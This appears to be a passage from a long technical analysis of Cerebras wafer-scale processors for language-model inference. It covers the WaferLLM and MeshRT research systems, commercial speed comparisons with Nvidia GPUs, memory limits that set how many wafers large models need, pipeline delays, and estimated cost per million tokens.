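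WaferLLM speeds up decode by adding partial results faster. Suppose 400 cores in a row each hold one number. In Cerebras's sample code, a running total passes along the row, so the last addition waits for nearly 400 earlier ones. WaferLLM divides the row into 20 groups of 20 cores. All the groups add their numbers at the same time, and then the wafer adds the 20 group totals. This takes about 40 sequential steps instead of 400. More levels of grouping would reduce the steps further, but each level uses up some of the few routes that a core's router can store. According to *Wafer-Scale AI Compute*, this method multiplies a matrix by a single list of numbers 2.5 to 3 times faster than algorithms designed for GPU clusters when both run on a mesh.

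Prefill needs a different method because it multiplies whole matrices. The cores pass blocks of the matrices around a ring. Cores laid out in a line would normally need one long link from the last core back to the first, and every step would wait for that link. WaferLLM reorders the ring so that no message travels more than two cores. With five cores, for example, the ring 1-2-3-4-5 is laid out in the order 1, 2, 5, 3, 4. This cuts the total time for these multiplications by a factor of 1.3 to 2.

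WaferLLM also spreads the KV cache across rows of cores as the cache grows. GPU software adds each new token's entries at the end of the cache. On a wafer, this would fill the memory of one row while other rows still had space, so WaferLLM shifts older entries to neighboring rows. The wafer can then store entries for several hundred times as many tokens.

To see how much these methods matter, He and colleagues adapted two existing compilers to the WSE-2. Ladder, designed for processors with shared memory, generated about 15 tokens per second with Llama 3 8B. T10, designed for chips whose cores can all reach one another equally fast, generated 418. WaferLLM generated 2,700 on the same wafer, with the same memory bandwidth.

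Another test compared WaferLLM with Nvidia's A100, a GPU made with the same generation of TSMC's manufacturing process as the wafer. Each machine ran Llama 3 8B for one user, with a prompt and an answer of about 4,000 tokens each. An energy ratio above 1 means that the wafer produced more tokens per unit of energy than the A100.

| | Tokens per second | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 A100 | 78 | 0.92 |
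| 8 A100s in one server | 260 | 2.22 |
| 16 A100s in two servers | 164 | 7.02 |
| WSE-2 with WaferLLM | 2,700 | – |

Eight GPUs were only 3.3 times as fast as one, and 16 were slower than eight because they had to communicate over a slower network between servers. The wafer was about ten times as fast as the best GPU setup, but a single A100 used slightly less energy per token than the wafer. The energy ratios match power ratings of about 15 kilowatts for the wafer and 400 watts for each GPU, so they probably don't reflect measured power use.

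With a large batch, an A100 would also produce many more tokens for only somewhat more power, so the comparison supports the claim that the wafer is faster, but not that it generally uses less energy per token.

Tests of one operation show a much larger difference. The WaferLLM paper reports that the WSE-2 multiplied a matrix by a single list of numbers up to 606 times as fast as an A100 and used one-sixteenth of the energy. The wafer took about 2 microseconds for a 2.1 GB matrix, so it read about 1 petabyte per second, or 5% of its rated bandwidth. The A100 read about 1.7 terabytes per second, close to its limit of around 2. The paper attributes the wafer's shortfall to cores that can't fully overlap reading with arithmetic, idle cores near the edges, and long paths between cores.

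Running a whole model reduces the advantage from 606-fold to about 35-fold. Each WSE-2 core has only 48 KB of memory, so WaferLLM cannot spread every layer over the whole wafer. It places layers in separate regions, and with one user most regions are idle at any moment. The WaferLLM paper estimates that this cuts chip utilization to about a fifth. It suggests that cores with more memory and faster arithmetic could allow more than 10,000 tokens per second.

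### MeshRT

Other users' tokens could fill the idle regions, but WaferLLM handles multiple users poorly. It processes a fixed batch, so a short request keeps its place in the batch until the longest one finishes. In the MeshRT paper, He and colleagues calculate that with eight requests, this wastes 45% to 68% of the decode arithmetic, depending on the model and the kind of conversation.

GPU servers avoid this waste by replacing each finished request immediately, with the host managing the queue. On the wafer, communicating with the host at every step would take too long. Mixture-of-experts models add hundreds of further decisions for each token, because the cores can't start the expert computations until the router has selected the experts. If the host managed all these decisions, waiting for it would take up 65% to 78% of each step.

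MeshRT puts the instructions for these events into each core's program in advance. When a request ends or a token needs a certain expert, a few extra bytes travel with the token's data and determine what the next cores do. On a CS-3, this adds 25 to 40 microseconds per token compared with WaferLLM, which slows each user's text generation by about 7% to 9%. In return, several users' tokens can move through different regions of the wafer at once. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, MeshRT produces 64,600 tokens per second in total and 2,770 per user, enough for about 23 users at that speed.

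Putting more requests in each region can reduce throughput. With Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, throughput fell from 29,700 to 10,100 tokens per second when He and colleagues put four requests in each region instead of two. The larger group needed four times as many cores per layer, so fewer layers could work at the same time. A GPU server, by contrast, usually gains throughput from a larger batch until it runs out of memory.

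He et al. compared MeshRT with Nvidia H200 GPUs running SGLang, a widely used serving program. They matched each CS-3 with 20 H200s, which together have roughly the same power rating. The two columns on the right show MeshRT's throughput divided by the GPUs' throughput, first with both systems tuned for speed per user and then with both tuned for throughput.

| Model | Wafers | MeshRT, tokens/s per user | H200s, tokens/s per user | Throughput ratio, tuned for speed | Throughput ratio, tuned for throughput |
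|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2,163 | 355 | 13.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 | 2,770 | 393 | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 6 | 1,085 | 243 | 1.7 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 1,647 | 276 | 10.6 | 1.2 |

The speeds per user in the table come from the tests tuned for speed, in which MeshRT was 4.5 to 7 times as fast as the GPUs. In the tests tuned for throughput, the wafer's lead in total output shrank to between 1.2 and 2.3 times on three models, and it produced less than the GPUs on Qwen3.5-35B. Each user still got text 3.7 to 8.4 times faster from the wafers. If these results hold in practice, a wafer can serve each user quickly without having low throughput for the power it uses.

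When tuned for throughput, the GPUs processed prompts during prefill at 9 to 22 times MeshRT's total rate, because prefill needs dense arithmetic and gains little from the wafer's bandwidth. The wafer is therefore better suited to writing a long answer to a short question than to summarizing a long document.

The totals are partly estimates. For the two larger models, He and colleagues measured individual layers on two wafers and projected the speed of the whole system. They calculated the smaller models' results from measurements of the models' parts. They measured the best small group of GPUs and multiplied its output, which favors the GPUs because it assumes perfect scaling. The energy comparison uses manufacturers' power ratings. The prompts were only about 4,000 tokens long.

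The hardware on both sides is also no longer the newest. The B200's HBM is about 1.7 times as fast as the H200's, and the CS-4 runs the wafer at twice the CS-3's clock speed. MeshRT also needs a lot of space because each core keeps a copy of its complete program, so even a model with 9 billion weights took two wafers.

### Speeds of commercial services

Cerebras's commercial software is separate from these research systems, and most public figures for its speed come from the company. Several are based on measurements by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI services. The table lists speeds per user. The GPU figures in the first two rows are derived from ratios that Cerebras published.

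| Date | Model | Cerebras | Fastest GPU result cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Llama 70B | 2,100 tokens/s | about 130 tokens/s |
| Late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 969 tokens/s | about 80 tokens/s |
| May 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 2,522 tokens/s | 1,038 tokens/s |

Cerebras chose the comparisons in the first two rows. It also advertised a 68-fold lead over large cloud companies on Llama 70B. That ratio implies that the clouds delivered about 31 tokens per second, a typical speed for operators that use large batches to save money. It therefore reflects how the clouds chose to run their GPUs as well as what the GPUs could do.

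Nvidia chose the model for the 2025 comparison. That May, it announced that eight Blackwell GPUs had generated more than 1,000 tokens per second for one user of Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights. A week later, Cerebras (2025) published a result on the same model. Artificial Analysis measured both results, and its chief executive endorsed Cerebras's record in that company's announcement.

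Cerebras was 2.4 times as fast as the eight B200s, although a single wafer has more than 300 times their memory bandwidth. Software partly explains the GPUs' speed. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick* attributes a fourfold gain over an earlier Blackwell result to 8-bit weights, speculative decoding with a draft model made for Maverick, and other changes. The earlier speed would have been around 260 tokens per second, about a tenth of Cerebras's.

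The MeshRT paper cites OpenAI's 2026 figure of more than 1,000 tokens per second for Codex-Spark, a coding model that the company serves on Cerebras hardware. Xie and colleagues say Codex-Spark has the same architecture as GPT-OSS-120B, for which MeshRT's projected speed is 1,647 tokens per second with short prompts. The two figures are at least consistent, although OpenAI's is a minimum and commercial users often send much longer prompts.

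Tests of a commercial service measure how fast one customer receives text, but not how many others share the machine. Almost any hardware delivers text faster to each customer when it serves fewer of them at once, so these speeds cannot show what a token costs to produce.

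## How many wafers a large model needs

When a wafer-scale processor generates text, the model's weights and its users' KV caches must all fit in SRAM, and each wafer has only 44 GB. A large model therefore needs dozens of wafers to serve even one user. The number of wafers depends on the model's size, the length of the requests and how many requests run at once.

### From gigabytes to machines

Dividing the memory needed by the memory available gives the smallest possible number of wafers:

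wafers = (weights + KV cache per request × concurrent requests) ÷ 44 GB

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has about 120 billion weights, which take up 60 GB at 4 bits each. Half of its 36 layers attend to only the last 128 tokens, so only the other 18 need a cache that grows with the conversation. Each of those 18 stores 1,024 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 37 KB per token, or 4.7 GB for a request of 128,000 tokens. Holding the weights and the cache for one such request takes two wafers, and holding the weights and the caches for 256 takes 29.

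DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights, takes up 800 GB at 4 bits per weight, enough to fill more than 18 wafers. Xie and colleagues estimated in August 2026 that the model needs at least 20 wafers with a context window of one million tokens, and about 40 to handle 256 requests at once. The second 20 wafers add 880 GB, which works out to about 3.5 GB of cache per request. The 40 systems would cost over $20 million and use about a megawatt.

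Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288 GB of HBM, 6.5 times the capacity of a wafer. Each of its eight HBM stacks holds 36 GB. The table shows the minimum number of each processor needed to fit a large model in memory.

| Model and load | Memory needed | WSE-3 wafers | Blackwell Ultra GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, 1 request of 128,000 tokens | 65 GB | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 256 requests of 4,000 tokens | 98 GB | 3 | 1 |
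| GPT-OSS-120B, 256 requests of 128,000 tokens | 1,270 GB | 29 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, weights only | 800 GB | 19 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 256 requests | about 1,760 GB | 40 | 7 |

Real deployments need more wafers or GPUs than the table shows, because programs and intermediate results also take up memory. The research system MeshRT, for example, used eight wafers for GPT-OSS-120B. The GPU counts also don't account for speed. Seven GPUs could hold DeepSeek V4 Pro and its caches, but they would generate text for each user far more slowly than wafers would.

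The difference in memory capacity is even larger at equal cost. Xie and colleagues calculate that the money for 24 CS-3s would buy five 72-GPU racks, each with 20 TB of HBM. Together, the racks would have about 95 times as much memory as the wafers.

### Fitting whole layers

Dividing a model's size by the memory on one wafer gives too low a count if the layers don't fill each wafer exactly. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with about 3 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 1,500 GB, which would fit on 35 wafers, but Cerebras's method requires 59.

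K3 has 93 layers of about 16 GB each. Of these, 69 use linear attention, which keeps a small, fixed-size record for each request instead of a growing KV cache. Two such layers fit on a wafer, so all 69 need 35 wafers. The other 24 layers use ordinary attention and need room for KV caches, so Cerebras gives each one its own wafer, which leaves 28 GB per wafer for the caches.

Every request needs cache space on all 24 of those wafers, so the 28 GB limits how many requests the system can handle at once. Chieng assumes an average request of 256,000 tokens and one byte per stored number. If K3 stores 576 numbers per token in each ordinary layer, as DeepSeek-V3 does, a request takes about 0.15 GB on each wafer and the system has room for about 190 at once.

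### Why a wafer still holds only 44 GB

Cerebras's first wafer, made on TSMC's 16 nm process, had 18 GB of SRAM. The second, at 7 nm, had 40 GB, and the third, at 5 nm, had 44 GB, an increase of only 10%. According to Xie and colleagues, the number of logic transistors grew by about 50% from the second wafer to the third.

SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. Xie and colleagues report that the cells are no smaller in the most common version of TSMC's 3 nm process than at 5 nm, and expect little improvement at 2 nm and beyond. A newer process would give Cerebras faster or more efficient cores, but hardly any more memory in the same area.

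Cerebras could devote more of the wafer to SRAM, which already takes up half of it. Raising the share to three-quarters would give 66 GB per wafer and leave half as much room for cores. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights would then need 13 wafers instead of 19, each with about half the arithmetic throughput. Even a wafer with no cores would hold only about 88 GB.

Groq's smaller chips have only 500 MB of SRAM each, but Nvidia, which licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, plans to stack extra layers of SRAM on a later version. Stacking is harder on a wafer-scale processor because the two wafers have to bond and work across their whole width, whereas a manufacturer that cuts a bonded pair into chips can throw away the bad ones.

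### Why so little data can leave the wafer

GPU makers get around the memory limit of one chip by connecting many chips with fast links. The WSE-3 has 12 Ethernet links that together carry 150 GB per second, a sixth of a single Blackwell GPU's NVLink bandwidth. The wafer's cores can read its entire 44 GB of memory in about 2 microseconds, but moving that much data on or off the wafer takes 0.29 seconds. If Cerebras kept the weights of Llama 3 70B outside the wafer and sent them in for every token, each token would take almost a second.

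The bandwidth is low because of how TSMC prints the wafer. All 84 fields must have the same circuits in the same positions so that the wires line up between neighboring fields. Fast links off the wafer need special circuits, which Xie and colleagues estimate take up 1 to 3 mm² each. If Cerebras added such a circuit to the fields at the edge, it would also have to add one to each of the 50 interior fields, where the circuit could not connect to anything outside.

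Adding ten more link circuits of 2 mm² each to every field would take up 1,680 mm² of the wafer, and about 1,000 mm² of that would be useless. The circuits would also leave holes in the grid of cores that messages would have to go around, slowing the communication that already accounts for much of the time per token. Cerebras could in theory use a different mask for the edge fields, but Xie and colleagues consider swapping masks partway through a wafer too risky, because the fields might no longer connect properly.

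For its size, the wafer has very little bandwidth at its edge: about 0.17 GB per second per millimeter, roughly one-130th of Nvidia's figure.

### What a pipeline requires

Cerebras has to use pipeline parallelism because off-wafer bandwidth is so low. Wafers pass each other only the current token's activations, the list of numbers that represents it. For Llama 3 70B this is 8,192 numbers, or 16 KB, which takes about a tenth of a microsecond to send at full bandwidth.

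GPU operators often split each layer across many chips, or spread a mixture-of-experts model's experts over them, and both methods require the chips to exchange data in every layer. In K3, sending tokens to experts on other wafers and collecting the results would take two exchanges in each of the 93 layers. Each exchange through a CS-4's network switches takes 3 microseconds, so this would add about 560 microseconds per token. A pipeline of 59 wafers with direct links of 2 microseconds each adds 118 microseconds. Xie and colleagues note another problem with spreading out the experts: some receive many more tokens than others, and the rest have to wait for them.

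In a pipeline, a token occupies one wafer at a time, so a single request would leave 58 of K3's 59 wafers idle. Operators avoid this by sending other requests in behind it. Chieng compares the system to an assembly line, in which each stage works on a different request. If only ten users were active, at most ten of the 59 wafers would be busy, and the owner would still be paying for all of them.

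Each wafer can also process a small group of requests together, called a micro-batch. Keeping every wafer busy takes as many requests as there are wafers, multiplied by the size of the micro-batch. All these requests need KV caches, which leads to a limit that extra wafers don't remove:

memory needed per wafer = weights ÷ wafers + micro-batch size × KV cache of one request

Doubling the number of wafers halves the share of the weights stored on each one. It also halves the share of each request's cache that a wafer holds, but the pipeline then needs twice as many requests to stay full, so each wafer still needs the same amount of memory for caches.

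At 16 bits, a 128,000-token request to Llama 3 70B has a 42.9 GB cache. With one such request in progress per wafer, each wafer has only 1.1 GB left for weights. Holding the model's 140 GB of weights would then take 127 wafers, but the model has only 80 layers to divide among them. Eight wafers would have room for the caches of only four such requests, so at least half the wafers would be idle at any moment. Cerebras's original four-wafer arrangement had 36 GB left after loading the weights, which is too little for the cache of even one such request.

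DeepSeek V4 Pro fits much better. On 40 wafers, its weights take up 20 GB of each wafer, and the remaining 24 GB can hold caches for a micro-batch of six or seven requests. That gives about 270 requests in total, close to the 256 in the SemiAnalysis estimate.

Needing so many requests prevents the operator from running a large model efficiently for a small number of customers. Xie and colleagues argue that it defeats the purpose of a processor whose strength is running small batches quickly, but each wafer still handles only a few requests at a time, and each user can still receive text quickly. Chieng adds that Cerebras's production systems divide the work into many more stages than there are wafers, which raises the number of requests needed to fill them.

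Each additional wafer also adds delay to every token. The next table gives the total for a full trip through the pipeline, using the shortest delays between wafers on the CS-3 and CS-4. The last column shows the highest speed per user that the CS-4's delays would allow if everything else took no time.

| Model | Wafers | Delay on CS-3 | Delay on CS-4 | Speed limit from CS-4 delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
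| Llama 3 70B | 4 | 20 microseconds | 8 microseconds | 125,000 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, smallest setup | 20 | 100 microseconds | 40 microseconds | 25,000 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 256 requests | 40 | 200 microseconds | 80 microseconds | 12,500 tokens/s |
| Kimi K3 | 59 | 295 microseconds | 118 microseconds | 8,500 tokens/s |

These delays are tolerable at today's speeds. At 1,000 tokens per second, each token takes 1,000 microseconds, and K3's 59 transfers between wafers would use 12% of that time on a CS-4. But Cerebras is targeting up to 5,000 tokens per second on the largest models with the CS-5, or 200 microseconds per token, and the transfers would use more than half of that. Cerebras would need faster links, fewer wafers per model, or speculative decoding, which can produce several tokens per pass through the wafers.

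### How long real requests are

The number of wafers depends heavily on request length, and coding agents send very long requests. A coding agent works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running tests and editing code, and at each step it sends the model the whole history again. Many sessions start above 100,000 tokens because the instructions and tool descriptions are long.

Xie and colleagues measured this by routing traffic from tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor through a program that recorded it anonymously. They collected about 432,000 requests with 80 billion tokens, which works out to an average of about 185,000 tokens per request. The median request had about 96,300 tokens, and almost half had more than 128,000. The average matters more than the median for planning memory, because a few very long requests can take up as much space as many short ones.

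In May 2026, Cerebras's public service accepted at most 128,000 tokens per request, and the company planned for an average of 64,000. Xie and colleagues think this average was low because customers with longer requests could not use the service. In October, Chieng assumed 256,000 tokens, four times that average, but only as an example.

SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentX, that also has long inputs. It replays real Claude Code and Codex sessions, with a median input of 140,000 tokens. Both datasets cover coding agents, and ordinary chat requests are often much shorter. But coding is one of the main uses companies sell fast text generation for.

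Most of each agent request repeats the one before. In AgentX, a server that kept every KV cache could reuse 99.2% of the tokens in a typical request, leaving only about 1,100 new ones to process. The caches must be stored while the agent runs a test or searches for a file, and keeping them in SRAM would take up space that other users need. Cerebras therefore adds an ordinary server with 6 TB of DRAM to each CS-3 to store them. Moving the caches back onto the wafers takes several milliseconds, according to Xie and colleagues, and this delays the first token of each answer. Agents encounter this delay often because they make many short requests.

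### Which models have run on wafers

Until mid-2026, the models that Cerebras offered seemed to confirm that wafers were best for small and medium-sized models. In May, Xie and colleagues found that the largest model in full production on Cerebras's public service was GPT-OSS-120B. Larger models, up to GLM 4.7 with 355 billion weights, were available only as previews. Cerebras had withdrawn Llama 70B and 405B from the service, possibly because they cost too much to serve, and had never offered DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2 on it, although both were among the most popular open models of 2025.

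OpenAI also began with a smaller model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which it released on Cerebras hardware in February 2026. It was OpenAI's first production model to run on non-Nvidia chips, according to *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026).

Much larger models followed within months. The table compares the main ones with Codex-Spark.

| Date | Model | Weights | Speed per user |
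|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | about 120 billion | over 1,000 tokens/s |
| Mid-2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 981 tokens/s |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | undisclosed | up to 750 tokens/s |

The speed for Kimi K2.6 comes from a benchmark reported by the news site myainews. The model's weights would need at least 12 wafers if stored at 4 bits each. Cerebras offers Kimi K2.6 and other large models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5.1, to businesses on dedicated machines.

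GPT-5.6 Sol is the most important case because it was OpenAI's most capable model at the time. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that Sol would run on Cerebras hardware up to 14 times as fast as the standard service. Only selected customers got access at first, and OpenAI planned to add more as capacity grew.

The companies have not said how many wafers Sol needs. Cerebras (2026) says it splits the model at layer boundaries across several CS-3s, and that the weights, precision and "context configuration" are the same as on OpenAI's standard service. A week earlier, Xie and colleagues predicted that OpenAI would save memory by limiting Sol's context on wafers to 256,000 tokens instead of the full million. Cerebras's statement appears to contradict this, though Cerebras does not give a context length.

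OpenAI may have designed Sol to fit Cerebras's wafers. mtslive's *The Sol Also Rises* points out that OpenAI reportedly finished the model's initial training in March 2026, two months after announcing its Cerebras deal. The timing is weak evidence, because OpenAI probably chose the model's size before that training began. If OpenAI did design Sol to fit, the wafer's memory limited the size of its best model.

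OpenAI started the Ultrafast mode of its next fast model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on Nvidia GPUs rather than wafers, according to a CNBC report cited by 杨 in *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*. After speculation followed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Cerebras a close partner. Citi analysts expected new models to start on the AI companies' own hardware and move to Cerebras later. None of this shows whether memory was the reason for the switch.

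Sol and Kimi K2.6 show that wafers can run very large models at high speed, so wafers are not technically limited to small models. However, large models take many wafers and need enough simultaneous users to keep those wafers busy.

Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* (2026) reports Cerebras's claim that the CS-4 can exceed 1,000 tokens per second on models with more than 10 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, 10 trillion weights would fill at least 114 wafers, or 38 racks. Transfers between wafers would take about 230 microseconds per token, which is within the 1,000 microseconds available at that speed, so they do not rule out the claim. For the CS-5, Cerebras mentions models with more than 50 trillion weights. With 44 GB per wafer, these would need at least 569 wafers, and the transfers alone would take over 1,100 microseconds per token at the CS-4's delay. The CS-5 probably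 needs more memory per wafer, faster links or both to run such a model at 1,000 tokens per second.

### Ways to need fewer wafers

Model designers have made KV caches much smaller, mainly to save memory on GPUs. In GPT-3, each attention head (a part of a layer that looks back at earlier tokens) stores its own keys and values. Patel and Singh calculate that a 128,000-token context would take up 618 GB, as much as 14 wafers hold. Llama 3 70B needs only 42.9 GB because groups of heads share their keys and values. DeepSeek's models instead compress the keys and values into a shorter list, which reduces the cache to about a tenth of what separate heads would need. Most of K3's layers have no cache that grows with the context.

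These changes led Xie and colleagues to soften their criticism. DeepSeek V4 Pro at 4 bits needs about as many wafers for its weights as Llama 3.1 405B did at 16 bits, and its caches are far smaller. Since Cerebras has already served the older model, they accept that wafers might be attractive even for models with more than a trillion weights, if enough requests arrive at once.

GPUs benefit from smaller caches too, so the change makes more models practical on wafers without necessarily closing the gap with GPUs.

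Storing each weight in fewer bits also reduces the number of wafers needed. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights would fill 73 wafers at 16 bits, 37 at 8 bits and 19 at 4 bits. Patel and Singh describe methods that reduce weights to 3 or 4 bits with little loss of accuracy. Most of the saving comes from getting down to 4 bits, and going to 3 would only reduce the count from 19 to 14.

Moving prefill to GPUs, as NVIDIA and Cerebras announced in December 2026, means the wafers don't have to process prompts. The GPUs still have to send the resulting KV cache to the wafers, where it must fit during decode.

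The most ambitious plan is the CS-6's stacked DRAM, which Cerebras began developing in 2024. Cerebras expects it to cut the equipment a model needs by a factor of about ten. If that reduction comes entirely from memory, each wafer would need around 440 GB, and K3 would fit on about six wafers instead of 59. The pipeline would then need far fewer requests to stay full and would lose much less time to transfers. But weights would be slower to read from DRAM than from SRAM, and Cerebras has not published the DRAM's bandwidth.

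Cerebras is also working with the optical-component company Ranovus on a second wafer that would send data out as light. The links could then leave from the whole surface instead of just the edge, so circuits in the middle would no longer be far from a link. Cerebras says the project is for scientific computing and that language models don't need the extra bandwidth. The claim about language models is plausible for activations, which are tiny, but faster links would also move KV caches on and off the wafer more quickly.

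Xie and colleagues doubt that either kind of stacking will be ready soon. A bonded pair of whole wafers has to withstand heating and cooling across its full width. Optical parts work only within a narrow temperature range, but they would sit directly against a processor that uses tens of kilowatts. Manufacturers would also have to align the optical fibers precisely over the wafer, which is still difficult on ordinary chips.

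## What a token costs on a wafer and on a GPU

Neither Cerebras nor OpenAI publishes what it costs to produce a token on a wafer, so outsiders can only estimate it from the price of the machines, how many users they serve at once and how fast they serve them. Public benchmarks supply most of these numbers for GPUs.

### What a CS-3 costs to build and to buy

Xie and colleagues estimated that the parts of a CS-3 and its 6 TB memory server cost about $350,000 before memory prices began to climb in late 2025. They have since raised the estimate to $450,000. If the server's DRAM accounts for the whole increase, its price rose by about $17 per gigabyte.

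TSMC charges about $20,000 for the wafer, less than 5% of the CS-3's bill of materials, although the processor is usually the most expensive part of an AI server. The extra masks for each batch of wafers add substantially to the wafer's cost. Xie and colleagues believe Vicor, which makes the power modules, earns almost as much from each system as TSMC does. If Vicor's share is around $20,000, each of the 84 modules costs about $240. The custom cooling is also expensive, and Cerebras assembles the machines itself instead of paying a contract manufacturer. Other parts include 12 programmable chips that convert the wafer's signals to Ethernet, and two AMD processors in the memory server.

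Manufacturing yield has little effect on the cost of a system because the wafer is such a small part of the total. If Cerebras had to throw away every second wafer, its parts bill would rise by only about 4%, before counting any extra masks.

Buyers pay more than the parts cost, but estimates of the price vary widely. Xie and colleagues compare one wafer with about $1 million of other hardware. They also say that 24 CS-3s cost as much as five racks of Nvidia's GB300. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) prices the slightly older GB200 rack at $3.3 million. If a GB300 rack cost the same, each CS-3 would cost about $690,000, and a more expensive rack would raise that figure. Kundu and colleagues assumed $2 million to $3 million in early 2025.

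SemiAnalysis estimates that 40 systems cost over $20 million, or a little more than $500,000 each, which is close to the cost of the parts. That figure is reasonable for Cerebras, which runs many of its own machines, but not for an outside buyer.

### A worked cost for wafers

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the open model with 1.6 trillion weights, needs about 40 wafers to serve 256 long requests at once. The calculation below uses that setup, and every input is an assumption.

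| Input | Assumed value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of CS-3s | 40 | SemiAnalysis's estimate for 256 requests |
| Price of each system | $1 million | Middle of the published estimates |
| Working life | 4 years | Hardware may last longer or become outdated sooner |
| Users served at once | 256 | About as many as the memory can hold |
| Speed per user | 1,000 tokens/s | Close to Cerebras's result for Kimi K2.6 |
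| Share of capacity in use | 100% | Best case |

The systems cost $40 million, and four years is about 126 million seconds, so the hardware costs $0.32 a second. In that second it produces 256,000 tokens:

$0.317 ÷ 0.256 million tokens = $1.24 per million tokens

At 500 tokens per second for each user, the same machines produce half as many tokens, and the cost doubles to $2.48.

The cost also rises in proportion to the price of each system. If an operator paid only for the parts, at $450,000 per system, a million tokens would cost $0.56. At $2.5 million per system, they would cost $3.10.

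These figures leave out power, buildings, staff and interest. Forty CS-3s use about a megawatt. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $80 an hour, or 9 cents per million tokens at the higher speed. Interest matters more, because repaying the $40 million over four years at 10% a year would add about a quarter to the hardware cost.

The throughput is the most doubtful input. No published test shows a wafer system serving 256 users at 1,000 tokens per second each on a model this large. The research system MeshRT produced 29,700 tokens per second with Qwen3.5-9B on two wafers. Each token takes about 18 billion FLOPs, so each wafer performed about 270 trillion FLOPs per second, or 1.7% of its dense peak.

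If DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 37 billion weights per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, each of the 40 wafers would have to run at 3% of its peak to produce 256,000 tokens per second. At the 1.7% that MeshRT achieved, each user would get about 560 tokens per second and the cost would be about $2.20. Cerebras's commercial software may well do better than MeshRT, a research prototype, but V4 Pro is a larger model than V3 and may use more weights per token. The $2.48 estimate is therefore safer than the $1.24 one.

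A CS-4 could halve these costs if it sells for the same price, since it runs the same wafer twice as fast.

### Idle time

An operator pays for the machines whether or not anyone is using them. The next table shows the hardware cost per million tokens when only some of the 256 places are occupied on average over the four years.

| Share of capacity in use | 1,000 tokens/s per user | 500 tokens/s per user |
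|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.24 | $2.48 |
| 75% | $1.65 | $3.30 |
| 50% | $2.48 | $4.95 |
| 25% | $4.95 | $9.90 |
| 10% | $12.40 | $24.80 |

Demand usually falls at night and on weekends, so an operator that buys enough machines for the busiest hour will have spare capacity most of the time. Coding agents also leave capacity idle because they stop generating text whenever they run a test or wait for a file. The operator therefore needs considerably more than 256 agents to keep 256 requests in progress.

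GPUs sit idle too, but their owners have more ways to use the spare capacity. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) point out in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* that software can move GPUs between prefill, ordinary service and fast service from hour to hour. A company that buys dedicated machines for fast service fixes its capacity when it places the order, so it is left with idle machines if it overestimates demand and has to turn customers away if it underestimates.

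### The same calculation for GPUs

SemiAnalysis runs an open benchmark called InferenceX, which measures how much text Nvidia and AMD GPUs produce at different speeds per user. It repeats each test with many batch sizes and ways of splitting the model, and plots the best results as a curve. The benchmark does not cover Cerebras's machines.

In one configuration that Shan and colleagues describe, raising the speed per user roughly tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut each GPU's output by a factor of about 30, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. If these counts include only output tokens, each GPU served about 236 users at the lower speed, but each user needed more than one GPU at the higher speed.

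Converting the measurements into costs requires an hourly price, and GPU prices are unusually hard to determine at the moment. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied rental prices of $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300 on November 28, 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives $3.68 for a B200 in April. Part of the difference may come from the method, since that index averages prices from many providers and gives the largest clouds the most weight. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers and falling rents in late November, but EconoTimes reported a 4.7% rise in the B200's price in the week to November 28.

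Rent also covers the provider's electricity, building and profit, which the wafer calculation leaves out, so the purchase price makes a fairer comparison. At $3.3 million for a rack of 72, each GPU in a GB200 rack costs about $46,000, or $1.31 an hour over four years. The table applies all three prices to the two ends of the curve.

| Price per GPU-hour | Cost per million tokens at 25 tokens/s per user | Cost per million tokens at 260 tokens/s per user |
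|---|---|---|
| $1.31 (purchase only, over four years) | $0.06 | $1.82 |
| $3.68 (B200 rent, April 2026) | $0.17 | $5.11 |
| $9.52 (B200 rent, late November 2026) | $0.45 | $13.22 |

At 25 tokens per second, GPUs cost less than the wafer estimate of $1.24 at every price in the table. If we count only the hardware purchase, GPUs cost about a twentieth as much. At 260 tokens per second, wafers are cheaper if they stay busy and reach the assumed throughput.

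### The speed at which wafers become cheaper

A GPU operator can lower its cost per token by serving more users at once, each at a slower speed. The wafers in this example cannot take on more requests because 256 already fill their memory, so slowing each user down would only reduce the number of tokens produced. An operator would therefore run the wafers as fast as possible, even for customers who would accept 50 tokens per second, and the cost would stay at $1.24. Wafers become cheaper at the speed where the cost on GPUs rises above that amount.

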